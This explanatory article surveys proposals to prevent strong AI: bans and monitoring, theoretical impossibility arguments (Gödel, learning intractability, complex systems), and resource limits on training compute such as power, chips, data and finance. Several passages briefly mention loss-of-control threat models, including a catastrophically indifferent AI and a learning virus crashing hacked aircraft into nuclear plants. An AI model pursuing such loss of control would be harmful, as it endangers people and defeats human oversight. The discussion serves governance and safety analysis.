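# Preventing the development of strong AI: theoretical obstacles, a halt to technical progress, and international monitoring

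## What does preventing strong AI mean, and what ways have been proposed?

Strong AI is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. In the broad sense, preventing it means that nobody builds such a system, either ever or for a long time. That could happen in three ways. Theoretical or practical obstacles might block development without anyone intending it. Humanity might halt all technical progress, including AI. Or states might ban the dangerous part of AI development and monitor each other's compliance.

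In *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019) distinguish local solutions, which make one particular AI safe, from global solutions, which cover every AI on Earth. Prevention, however it happens, only makes sense as a global solution, because a company or country that abstains from building strong AI has prevented little if a competitor carries on.

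People who want to prevent strong AI mostly fear losing control of it. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) collects arguments that a very capable AI could do catastrophic damage by being indifferent to human values, which are hard to write into a machine's goals. Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes for himself, adds that safety research takes time, and that developers who build each new system before they can make it safe may destroy humanity. Some opponents find this danger speculative. Others take it seriously but object that prevention would postpone the benefits of a safe superintelligence and might concentrate power in the hands of its enforcers or give authoritarian governments an advantage. Carlsmith raises these worries himself, although he wants the world to be able to slow or stop AI development.

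### Strong AI, AGI and superintelligence

Strong AI covers both artificial general intelligence (AGI), which performs at about human level across cognitive tasks, and superintelligence (ASI), which is substantially better than humans at all of them. Sotala and Yampolskiy contrast AGI with "narrow" AI, which reaches human level only in particular domains such as chess or arithmetic, whereas an AGI would also cope with domains that are new to it. They note that most writers on superintelligence describe it only informally, for example as a machine that outdoes the cleverest human. They add that an AI could gain a large advantage without any deeper intelligence than a human's, by thinking faster or running many copies of itself.

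The boundary between narrow AI and AGI is a practical problem for anyone who wants to forbid AGI. Sotala and Yampolskiy treat the distinction as binary for simplicity but admit that it may be less clean. They cite the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt for the stronger claim that there is no clear division and that attempts to establish criteria have failed. A law against strong AI would therefore probably have to forbid something easier to measure, which is one reason so much of the debate concerns computing power.

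Philosophers use "strong AI" in a different sense. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, gave the name to the claim that a suitably programmed computer really is a mind and literally understands. Weak AI is the more modest claim that computers are useful tools for studying the mind. Searle argued against the strong claim with a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with an English rulebook that tells him which Chinese symbols to hand out in response to others. With good enough rules, his answers look exactly like a native speaker's, but he understands none of the Chinese. Searle concludes that running a program is never sufficient for understanding.

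Searle's argument concerns what goes on inside the machine, whereas strong AI in the sense of capability depends only on what the machine can do. Searle allows that the room's answers could be perfect, and a system with no mind might still design weapons or run companies. By contrast, the program Searle criticized, written by Roger Schank's group at Yale in the 1970s, only answered questions about simple stories set in restaurants. Its admirers said that it understood the stories, which made it a case of strong AI in Searle's sense, but its abilities were too limited to call for a treaty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Searle later restated his conclusion in terms of consciousness, but preventing strong AI in the sense of capability does not require a view on consciousness either.

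### How developers build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Its core is a very large set of numbers, the weights, which determine the model's output for a given input. Developers set the weights through training rather than by hand. Starting with more or less random values, they have the model predict the next fragment of a text, measure the error, and adjust every weight slightly to reduce it. They repeat this an enormous number of times. Further training on chosen examples and tasks turns the text predictor into something useful.

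Inference is running the finished model, as when someone types a question and gets an answer. A single answer needs only a tiny fraction of the computation used in training, though the total adds up when millions of people use the model. The difference matters for prevention because stopping a training run keeps a model from being created, while an existing model can spread as a file, and anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run it.

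Training needs data, algorithms and compute. The data are mostly text, images and program code. The algorithms are the methods by which the model learns, and with better ones it needs less computation to reach a given level of ability. Compute is computing power, which in practice means many thousands of specialised chips in data centres.

Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication of two numbers with decimals. A common rule of thumb for language models is:

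training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of text fragments in training

OpenAI's 2020 language model, GPT-3, has 175 billion weights. Training it on about 300 billion fragments of text took roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP. OpenAI has not published a figure for GPT-4, released in 2023, but outside estimates are around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about sixty times as much.

Such totals are easy to confuse with speeds, which count operations per second. Sotala and Yampolskiy give the top speed of the world's fastest supercomputer in November 2012 as 10¹⁶ operations per second. At that rate, a run of GPT-4's estimated size would have taken more than sixty years. Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common type in AI data centres, could do it in about two months if they ran at 40% of their peak speed. A FLOP count doesn't directly measure what a model can do, and improved algorithms steadily weaken the link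 between the two. It appeals to regulators because a run of this size needs a lot of hardware for weeks. Carlsmith sees compute as a significant source of leverage because frontier research, training and inference all need large amounts of it, and it comes from a very specific supply chain.

### The options in the two surveys

Sotala and Yampolskiy reviewed responses to the risk from AGI, from legal rights for machines to designs for safe ones. A small part of their survey covers prevention, under the headings of regulating research and relinquishing technology. Turchin and colleagues sorted global solutions by how many advanced AIs the world would have. One group has a single AI that stops all others, another has many AIs that police each other, and a third has humans merging with the machines. The remaining group, "No AI", has five entries, which the table assigns to the three ways of prevention.

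| Entry in the "No AI" group | Forms it might take | Way of prevention |
|---|---|---|
| International ban | A treaty with a UN agency that inspects and enforces | Monitored ban |
| Legal relinquishment | Laws against self-improving systems in the most developed countries | Monitored ban |
| Technical impossibility | AGI proves unbuildable, or unbuildable for a long time | Unintended obstacles |
| Destruction of the capability to build AI | War, machine-breaking, a staged small catastrophe | Halt to progress as a whole, by force |
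| Slowdown | Economic decline, overregulation, loss of researchers, loss of interest in the field | Any of the three, depending on the cause |

In 2019, Turchin and colleagues thought unintended obstacles were unlikely to prevent strong AI. They saw no reason to assume that AGI was impossible, though they allowed that unforeseen technical challenges could delay it indefinitely. The field had already gone through two "AI winters", when interest collapsed after a wave of hype, but they thought the time when AI could be marginalized had probably passed. They also thought that the 2008 recession had no measurable effect on the speed of AI development, and that only an economic collapse large enough to disrupt global trade would measurably slow it.

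The idea of giving up technology more broadly is much older. Sotala and Yampolskiy trace it to the writer Samuel Butler, who in the nineteenth century called for war to the death against machines. More recently, Anthony Berglas proposed outlawing the production of more powerful computer hardware and destroying existing processors, though he later told Sotala and Yampolskiy that he no longer thought this could work. The inventor Ray Kurzweil defends a milder form, "fine-grained relinquishment", which would ban particular dangerous lines of work and let the rest proceed. Most writers in the survey reject the broad form. Sotala and Yampolskiy do not consider relinquishment proposals of any kind viable, because nobody has ever permanently given up a general, multi-use technology like AGI.

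Sotala and Yampolskiy look more favorably on regulation, which they support in general, although they are unsure which kind would be most effective. They argue that states have brought many technologies under international rules, and that an arms race for AGI would be one of the worst outcomes. The most detailed plan they found, by Grant Wilson, is a treaty under which a body of experts would decide whether a line of research gave grounds for a "reasonable level of concern". If it did, states would have to regulate that research or even temporarily prohibit it.

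Turchin and colleagues doubt that a ban was feasible in 2019. They think it would need an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear facilities, but with much tighter and faster control. An agency with that much power, including the power to use force, would in their view amount to a world government for containing AI. They expect states to consent to one only after a spectacular accident, such as a virus with learning abilities crashing hundreds of hacked aircraft into nuclear power plants.

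Both surveys also consider restricting a scarce input to AI development. Turchin and colleagues list supercomputers, programmers, knowledge, electricity, internet access and chip factories. Chip factories are the rarest of these, with about 200 worldwide, each costing billions of dollars. Closing them would stop the supply of new computers but leave the existing ones, which might already be enough to build strong AI.

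The surveys are old for this field, and at least one of their premises needs updating. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite several authors who thought that a country could develop AGI in secret far more easily than nuclear weapons, because AGI would need much less infrastructure. They added that cutting-edge research tends to require major investments, which even modest surveillance might detect. This caveat is stronger now than it was in 2015, because frontier training runs on thousands of specialised chips. It would weaken if better algorithms reduced the hardware needed.

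### Slowdown, pause, halt and ban

Writers on this subject often use "slowdown", "pause", "halt" and "ban" loosely. In a slowdown, development continues at a lower pace. A pause stops development for a set time, such as six months, and ends on schedule whether or not anything has changed. A halt lasts until stated conditions are met, for example until researchers can show that the next system would be safe. A ban is the legal prohibition used to enforce a halt. Developers could also halt by informal agreement without a ban, and some could evade a ban if one existed.

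Proposals also differ in who stops development. Carlsmith describes two forms of restraint that a developer can practise alone. In "burning a lead", a company that is ahead of its rivals uses its advantage to do safety work, which gives it only as much time as its lead. In "dropping out of the race", it stops even though the others will overtake it. Neither prevents strong AI if the rivals keep going. That requires collective restraint, through national regulation for companies within one country and some kind of agreement between countries. The draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI, is a proposal for collective restraint.

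### Three tests

Proposals can fail for different reasons, so it helps to ask whether each one is technically feasible, whether the parties would agree to it, and how long it would last.

Technical feasibility is whether the measure would work if the people in charge wanted it to. For a ban, this includes verification, which is how each party checks that the others are keeping the agreement.

Political feasibility depends on what the parties believe. Carlsmith illustrates this with a simple model of two rival countries. Suppose that the chance of human extinction is 50% if the first country builds superintelligence, 60% if the second does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the second country is racing, the first lowers the risk by building superintelligence first. If the second holds back, the first would raise the risk from 10% to 50% by racing, which may well outweigh whatever it hoped to gain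 from winning. So mutual racing and mutual restraint can both be stable, and the outcome depends largely on what each side expects of the other. The percentages are invented, and a government that thinks the danger is imaginary would choose very different ones and might race whatever its rival did.

Even a measure that works and needs nobody's consent may not prevent strong AI permanently. Turchin and colleagues consider an extreme case in which a nuclear power sets off high-altitude explosions, whose electromagnetic pulses could destroy all unshielded electronics. Industry would stop, and mass starvation could follow. They reject the idea as morally unacceptable. They also do not expect it to be a lasting solution, because if civilisation recovered, it would regain the ability to build AI.

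## Is there a proof that strong AI cannot be built?

If strong AI were impossible, nobody would need to prevent it. Philosophers and scientists have argued for decades that it is impossible, and in 2024 a group of cognitive scientists and computer scientists published what they describe as a mathematical proof. None of these arguments has settled the question, and most of them, even if sound, would not rule out a dangerous machine.

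Arguments that machines cannot understand or be conscious, such as Searle's Chinese room, have little bearing on prevention. Arguments that there are limits to what machines can do are more relevant, but only if those limits cover abilities that people have reason to fear, such as outwitting whoever tries to switch the system off.

### The argument from Gödel's theorem

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel published his first incompleteness theorem, which is about formal systems. A formal system consists of a fixed list of axioms and fixed rules for deriving further statements from them. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. For any consistent system that can handle simple arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a statement that amounts to "this system cannot prove this statement". If the system could prove this statement, it could also prove that such a proof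 exists. But that contradicts the statement, so the system would be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore cannot prove the statement, so the statement is true.

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, drew a conclusion about minds from this. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A machine has a finite number of parts, so it has a finite number of types of operation and built-in assumptions. Whatever it can produce as true corresponds to a theorem of some formal system.
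2. If that system is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, it has a Gödel statement, which the machine cannot produce as true.
3. A human who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the statement is true.
4. So for any given machine there is something that a human mind can do and the machine cannot, and no machine is a complete model of the mind.

Adding the missing statement to the machine does not solve the problem, because the enlarged machine corresponds to a new formal system with a Gödel statement of its own. The same is true of a machine that keeps adding Gödel statements automatically. Lucas discusses a proposal by the logician Hartley Rogers for a machine that adopts unproven conjectures as provisional axioms and drops them if they lead to a contradiction. He answers that Gödel's method still applies if the machine picks its conjectures by definite rules, and that a machine that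 picks them at random will not convincingly imitate intelligence.

Alan Turing had already replied to what he called the "mathematical objection" in his 1950 article *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He accepted that every machine fails on some question, but pointed out that humans get questions wrong too. He added that outdoing one machine leaves "no question of triumphing simultaneously over all machines", in the words Lucas quotes. Lucas thinks this misses the point, since he is asking whether minds and machines are the same, and one difference is enough to show that they are not. That may be a fair answer for a philosopher of mind, but Turing's question of which is superior matters more to anyone worried about strong AI.

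The weakest step is the claim that a human can see that the Gödel statement is true. Gödel's reasoning shows only that the statement is true *if* the system is consistent, and a machine can derive that conditional too. To conclude that the statement is true, the human has to know that the system is consistent. This is difficult because, by Gödel's second theorem, no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Most mathematicians assume that ordinary arithmetic is consistent, but Lucas needs the same assumption for any machine proposed as a model of the human mind, and its formal system would have to contain everything that a human can prove. Nobody knows how to show that such a system is consistent. People contradict themselves, and early set theory, which looked like common sense, turned out to be inconsistent. The philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas that humans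 might be inconsistent machines, in which case the theorem would not apply to them.

Lucas replies that human inconsistencies are mistakes rather than policy. Anything can be derived from an inconsistent system, whereas people are selective about what they assert and drop a contradiction when they notice it. He concludes that a mind may reasonably assert its own consistency on informal grounds. This doesn't seem to be enough, because an engineer could also build a machine that drops contradictions when it finds them and asserts, without proof, that it is consistent. The human and the machine would then both rely on an assumption that neither can prove.

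The philosopher C. H. Whiteley pointed out in 1962 that the kind of argument Lucas uses against machines also applies to Lucas himself. Everyone else can see that the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence" is true, but Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it. We can infer very little about his intelligence from this.

The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He thinks mathematical insight involves something no computer can do, and looks for its source in physics that nobody yet understands. The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy notes in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) that Penrose leaves open whether thinking is computation in some wider sense. Penrose denies only that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, could think. His version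 faces the same difficulty about consistency. Even if he were right about the physics, strong AI might still be possible on a device that used it.

*The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that if Lucas's argument succeeds, nobody can build a machine with the same cognitive abilities as humans, even in principle. But the missing ability may be very small. Lucas calls the question that machines fail "niggling" and even trivial, and he allows that a machine may outdo human minds in nearly all respects. Since strong AI only has to match humans across *nearly* all cognitive tasks, a machine could qualify without being able to produce its own Gödel statement.

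Lucas even allows that a machine could be complex enough to get the Gödel question right. He writes that it would then no longer count as a machine, and that its builders would have created a mind. A government that feared losing control of such a system would probably have the same fear whether it was called a machine or a mind.

### The learning theorem of van Rooij and colleagues

Lucas wrote about machines that follow rules laid down by their designers, but developers now produce most of a system's abilities by training it on data. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* that this method cannot lead to human-like AI. They accept that thinking is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a human exists in principle, but they claim that finding it by machine learning is intractable.

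A problem is tractable if some method can solve it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, n. If the time grows as n², a problem of size 100 takes about 10,000 steps. If it grows as 2ⁿ, a problem of that size takes about 10³⁰ steps, and no realistic improvement in hardware would help much.

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data and may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The data are pairs of a situation s and a behaviour b that a human might show in it. The engineer draws these pairs from a distribution D, which gives the probability of each pair. A string of n zeros and ones describes each situation. B is the set of all possible behaviours and Bₛ the set of human-like ones in situation s. The engineer has to find a program A, no longer than a given limit K, that satisfies:

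probability that A(s) is in Bₛ ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

The fraction is the success rate of a random guess. If a human might do two of ten possible things, guessing works 20% of the time, and the program has to do slightly better. The margin ε(n) can be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than some fixed power of n, such as 1/n². The learning method doesn't have to work every time. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no tractable method can meet even this very low standard.

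Their proof is a reduction, which shows that a method for solving the engineer's problem would also solve another problem already known to be hard, which they call Perfect-vs-Chance. In that problem, someone receives strings labelled 0 or 1 and is promised that either a short, efficient program predicts every label correctly, or no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to find out which is the case. Hirahara proved in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (2022) that this task is NP-hard, meaning that it is at least as hard as every problem in the class NP. That class contains many problems whose solutions are easy to check but which nobody can solve quickly.

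Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a tractable learning method. One could give it the labelled strings, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and test the resulting program on fresh samples. One would repeat this enough times and keep the best program. If that program beat chance, the labels would have to be predictable, and if it didn't, they almost certainly would not be. The learning method would then have solved an NP-hard problem in reasonable time. The theorem assumes that this is impossible, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved.

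The main objection concerns D, the distribution the data come from. Van Rooij and colleagues describe the engineer's task with D as the distribution of human behaviour. But Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that D in the proof can be any distribution that a computer can efficiently sample, however little it resembles anything human. The proof establishes that no tractable method can learn *every* such distribution. Computer scientists already knew something close to this. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) traces it to Leslie Valiant, who observed in 1984 that no efficient method can learn a pseudorandom function, which is easy to compute but looks random to anyone without the key.

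Guerzhoy shows that the proof, if it worked, would also imply that learning to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection, is intractable, though neural networks have learned to do it. The mathematics stays the same when one replaces "human behaviour" with "the correct labels in ImageNet". The proof would also imply that learning to tell bright images from dark ones is intractable.

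A problem can be hard in general but easy in a particular case. Suppose a host must choose guests under conditions that each involve two people. At least one of Anna and Ben must come. If Anna comes, Clara must come too. Ben and Clara cannot both come. If the host invites Anna, then Clara comes and Ben stays at home, which satisfies every condition. With more guests, the host follows the consequences of each choice in the same way. If a choice leads to a contradiction, the host tries the opposite choice, and if that fails too, there is no solution. For 100 possible guests, this takes at most 200 attempts.

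The problem is much harder when conditions involve three people. If at least one of Anna, Ben and Clara must come, leaving out Anna doesn't determine which of the other two to invite. The host may have to guess, go back and guess again. There are about 10³⁰ possible guest lists for 100 people, and every known method takes exponentially long on the worst sets of conditions. The general problem, called satisfiability, is NP-hard, but it is still easy when every condition involves only two people. Guerzhoy uses the two-person version to argue that the difficulty of the problem about human behaviour likewise depends on the structure of that behaviour, which the proof leaves out.

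There is certainly a lot of structure. Human chess moves follow the rules of chess, for example, and photographs have regularities that some types of neural network are well suited to pick up. Guerzhoy argues that van Rooij and colleagues haven't shown that human behaviour as a whole is unlearnable, though he doesn't claim that this structure makes it learnable.

One might try to repair the proof by arguing that humans can carry out any algorithm, including encryption, so human behaviour does contain the hard cases. Guerzhoy answers that people need pen and paper for most complicated algorithms, and that learning may be much easier if the data include the intermediate steps. If the data leave out something essential, such as a secret key, no machine could learn to predict the encrypted messages. But no human observer could predict them either, so strong AI would not need this ability.

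The hard cases also depend heavily on the limit K. Hirahara notes that in his problem it is easy to find a rule that fits the data, using a standard method for solving linear equations. The hard part is deciding whether such a rule can be written as a short program, so the difficulty seems to come from the shortage of space rather than from the data. Van Rooij and colleagues mention that an engineer can buy more memory, but treat this as a new version of the problem with a larger K.

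They also conclude that existing systems fail even the theorem's low standard and look human-like only in undemanding tests. This is hard to reconcile with language models, which regularly choose a plausible next word out of tens of thousands, something random guessing would almost never do. Success at one size doesn't refute the theorem, because the theorem concerns how difficulty grows with n. But for the same reason, it doesn't establish the size at which learning becomes infeasible, and this could be well beyond anything strong AI requires.

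If the theorem did hold for human data, it would limit performance and so be a more serious obstacle than Lucas's argument. But it would limit only how well a system can imitate humans. By van Rooij and colleagues' measure, a chess move too good for any human to find counts as an error. Developers can also train a system by trial and error against a score, with no human examples, as they have done with chess programs. A system could fail the test for human-likeness and still have dangerous capabilities.

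### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that human intelligence is an ability of a complex system, the brain and nervous system, and that mathematics cannot model such a system well enough for a computer to emulate it. They conclude that AGI is impossible, since computers can only run mathematical models.

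Mathematics works well for modelling systems like the solar system, which has few kinds of parts and obeys fixed laws. Complex systems, as Landgrebe and Smith define them, keep changing, including in how their parts interact, so patterns in past data may not hold in the future. Conversation is one of Landgrebe and Smith's main examples. What someone says next can depend on shared history, tone of voice or a purpose that has just changed, so even a huge collection of old conversations may be a poor guide to the next one.

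The computer scientist William Rapaport (2023), in a review of the book, replies that Landgrebe and Smith have shown only a practical impossibility with current mathematics and haven't proved that no other kind of theory could succeed. He adds that a perfect model may be unnecessary and even unhelpful. Weather forecasting seems to support him, since the atmosphere is also a complex system and imperfect models give useful forecasts several days ahead.

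A machine may also be able to perform a task without modelling how the human mind performs it. A pocket calculator multiplies without any model of how people do mental arithmetic. Developers of neural networks adjust the weights until the output is good enough, without starting from a theory of the brain. To rule out strong AI, Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that no feasible model could perform the tasks, however it was built.

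Their case is probably strongest for tasks that consist of dealing with other minds, such as negotiating or running a company. But humans do these things without perfect models of each other. A defender can still argue that general intelligence means coping with situations unlike anything in the training data, and that no trained system will do this well enough. That is a prediction about performance, and benchmark results are better evidence about it than the mathematics of complex systems.

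If Landgrebe and Smith are right that nobody can emulate the human mind, then machines will not think as humans do, and perhaps will not understand or be conscious in the way humans are. But machines might still acquire dangerous capabilities by other means.

The existence of humans is some evidence that strong AI is possible. Guerzhoy argues that if physical processes on Earth produced creatures with human-level language, and producing them is computationally intractable in theory, then either the problems that computer scientists consider intractable are in fact tractable or something exponentially unlikely happened here. He finds the first easier to believe. The argument won't persuade someone who denies that the mind is a physical process. It also doesn't show that engineers can do the same soon, since evolution took billions of years and a whole planet. There is no proof that strong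 AI is possible, either. If anyone builds a system with human-level language, Guerzhoy expects the demonstration to come before any such proof.

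## Could scarce inputs or missing science slow development?

Even if strong AI is possible, developers could run short of the electricity, chips, data or money needed to build it. The amounts used to train frontier models have multiplied year after year. Some researchers also think the field lacks an essential idea, and that more of these inputs won't make up for it.

In August 2024, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources behind AI, published *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, a detailed study of how much AI training the available inputs could support. At the time, the compute used in frontier training was growing about fourfold a year. The study estimated the largest training run that each of four constraints would permit by 2030. It counted hardware in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same performance.

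| Constraint | Expected supply by 2030 | Largest feasible run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts (GW) | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across a US network of sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion text fragments, or the equivalent | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | A limit on speed, not supply | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

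Latency matters because training proceeds in steps, and each step takes at least as long as signals need to pass through the whole model. Developers can process more text per step, but beyond a certain point this helps less and less, so a large enough run would take too long no matter how many chips it used.

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, ten thousand times the estimated compute used for GPT-4, would probably be feasible by 2030. It expected power to be the first constraint, followed by chips. The largest run Epoch AI knows of so far, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and if training compute grows fourfold each year from then, developers would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in late 2029. The trend therefore seems roughly on course, but it has become harder to check because there is little data on the training compute of models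 since 2024 (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026).

### Electric power

Epoch AI's estimate of power needs started from Llama 3.1, which Meta trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100s. Including cooling and other equipment, each chip needed up to 1,700 watts, for a total of 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use 5,000 times as much computation. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, simpler number formats to halve the energy again, and runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times Llama's, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

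American power stations can produce up to about 1,200 GW, so 6 GW is only half a percent of the total. The difficulty is getting it to the right place in time. Even aluminium smelters don't use much more than 1 GW, and the most recent very large US power stations took around five years to build.

The wait for a high-power transformer was 24 to 30 months before 2020 and can now be five years, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Zhou's *US AI expansion hit by power shortages*. Sims (2026), in *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays*, reports that developers planned to open at least 16 GW of US data center capacity in 2026 but had only about 5 GW under construction, although building usually takes 12 to 18 months. Voters are also an obstacle. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count by *The Economist* of at least 20 US projects that developers cancelled in the first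 three months of 2026 because of local opposition. Wilden (2026), in *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*, reports that after the midterm elections in November, the analytics firm Orennia estimated that 191 GW of planned capacity was at new risk.

These figures overstate the effect on AI because developers announce far more than they build. Uptime Institute tracks more than 350 proposals for sites above 100 MW and expects only about a quarter of the planned power to come into use (*Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels*, 2026).

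Growth rates can mislead too, because the grid is much larger than data-centre demand. *A ‘mismatch in timing’* (Arshad, 2026) reports an estimate by the insurance broker Howden that data-centre power demand is growing 19% a year and the grid only 2%. On the US figures that Epoch AI used in 2024, 19% of the data centres' 20 GW is about 4 GW, while 2% of the country's average output of 477 GW is nearly 10 GW. There may be enough new electricity overall, though other users want it too and much of it will be in the wrong place.

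The biggest developers have found ways round the queue. xAI installed gas turbines for its Memphis site just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the largest site in November as the one Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Its capacity was 1,037 MW, which is more than the city of San Diego uses on average and already within the range Epoch AI had forecast for 2030. The record has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and at that pace it would pass 5 GW in late 2028. Power shortages have delayed many ordinary projects, but the size of the largest training runs depends on a few exceptional ones.

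### Chips and memory

An AI chip needs very fast memory, which manufacturers mount right next to the processor using a technique called advanced packaging. In 2024, Epoch AI saw this memory and advanced packaging as the main limits on chip production. Few companies can supply either, so a shortage is hard to fix quickly.

Production has nonetheless grown fast. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. That is slower than the sixfold growth of 2023, and signs of further slowing aren't statistically significant. The largest single site had computing power equivalent to about 80,000 H100 chips in August 2024, by Epoch AI's count, and Colossus 2 had the equivalent of 1.1 million two years later. AI companies can also outbid other buyers. Sims notes that they have diverted so much memory production that PCs and game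 consoles have become more expensive.

Development could still slow because training runs cannot outgrow chip sales for long. If runs grow four- or fivefold a year while chip sales grow 2.5-fold, each run needs a larger share of the world's chips than the last. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, which leaves some room at first. But serving customers requires the same chips as training, and Epoch AI found in May 2026 that demand for inference seemed to be growing much faster than supply. Anthropic already had to limit paying customers' usage that spring, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026).

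### Training data

Language models have been trained mostly on text that people wrote for other purposes, and the supply is limited. Epoch AI put the indexed web at about 500 trillion words in 2024 and expected it to grow by half by 2030. Images, video and audio might triple the usable total. Nobody knows how much of this material is good enough or how many times a model can usefully train on it, so data has the widest range in the table.

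Developers increasingly create their own data. They give a model problems that a program can check, such as mathematics or coding exercises, and strengthen whatever led to correct answers. The supply of these exercises is not limited by what people have written, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI systems could help design them. The method works less well where nobody can quickly check the answer, as with a business strategy or a diplomatic negotiation. A shortage of data might therefore hold back some abilities for years while others improve quickly, and strong AI would need nearly all of these abilities.

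### Money

A panel of executives whose companies rent out AI hardware said that capital has become the main bottleneck, according to The Information. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, puts the cost of a gigawatt of capacity at up to $50 billion, and meeting one projection of 2030 demand could cost nearly $7 trillion.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), which looks at how Anthropic pays for its hardware, reached a different conclusion. In November 2025 Anthropic announced a $50 billion building plan, although its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Lenders have since provided nearly $50 billion of debt. For the chips, they committed $34.5 billion to a separate company that buys Google's AI processors and leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom, which supplies those processors, promised to cover most of the possible losses on $30 billion of this. The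 other $4.5 billion has no such protection, and lenders charged 8.5% interest on it, compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt.

So lenders will back a company that spends far more than it earns, at least during a boom. A bust would be a harder test, because the guarantors also sell the equipment and would lose business just as their guarantees came due. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons growth might depart from its trend.

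The size of the economy sets a firmer but more distant limit. Epoch AI estimates that US investment in computing infrastructure reached 1.4% of GDP in early 2026, double its share before the boom. Four more doublings would take it to 22%, which is hard to imagine unless AI had already transformed the economy. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, suggests that growth in training compute could become three to four times slower after 2027–2029, at about the time natural text runs out. Repeating the scaling of the last six years would then take 20 to 25 years. If models haven't reached the crucial capabilities before the slowdown, they might need decades. The argument assumes that newer training methods mostly bring out abilities the model already has, rather than create general new ones.

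### Is an essential idea missing?

Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks more inputs will not be enough. *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (Alliancy, 2026) quotes him as calling large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He thinks text contains too little information about the physical world, and that an intelligent system needs an internal model of that world to predict the results of its actions and plan.

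He has also argued that errors accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of a fatal error at each step would complete 100 steps without one only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), and 500 steps less than 1% of the time. This would rule out long tasks only if the model can't notice and repair its mistakes.

For years, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's main objection has been that neural networks are unreliable. He argues that they fail unpredictably on cases unlike their training data, and that developers will need to combine them with explicit rule-based reasoning. According to *AGI has arrived* (Expansión, 2026), he disputes that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is AGI.

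If something essential were missing, scores would probably stall on tests that depend on it. ARC-AGI-3 was a good candidate. It puts the test-taker in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. Humans can solve all of the environments. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best frontier model scored 0.50% when the test came out in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. Astra reached 99.9% with different software around it, which used features OpenAI designed for managing the model's working notes. That score isn't comparable with the others, but it suggests that ordinary engineering could supply much of what the model still lacked.

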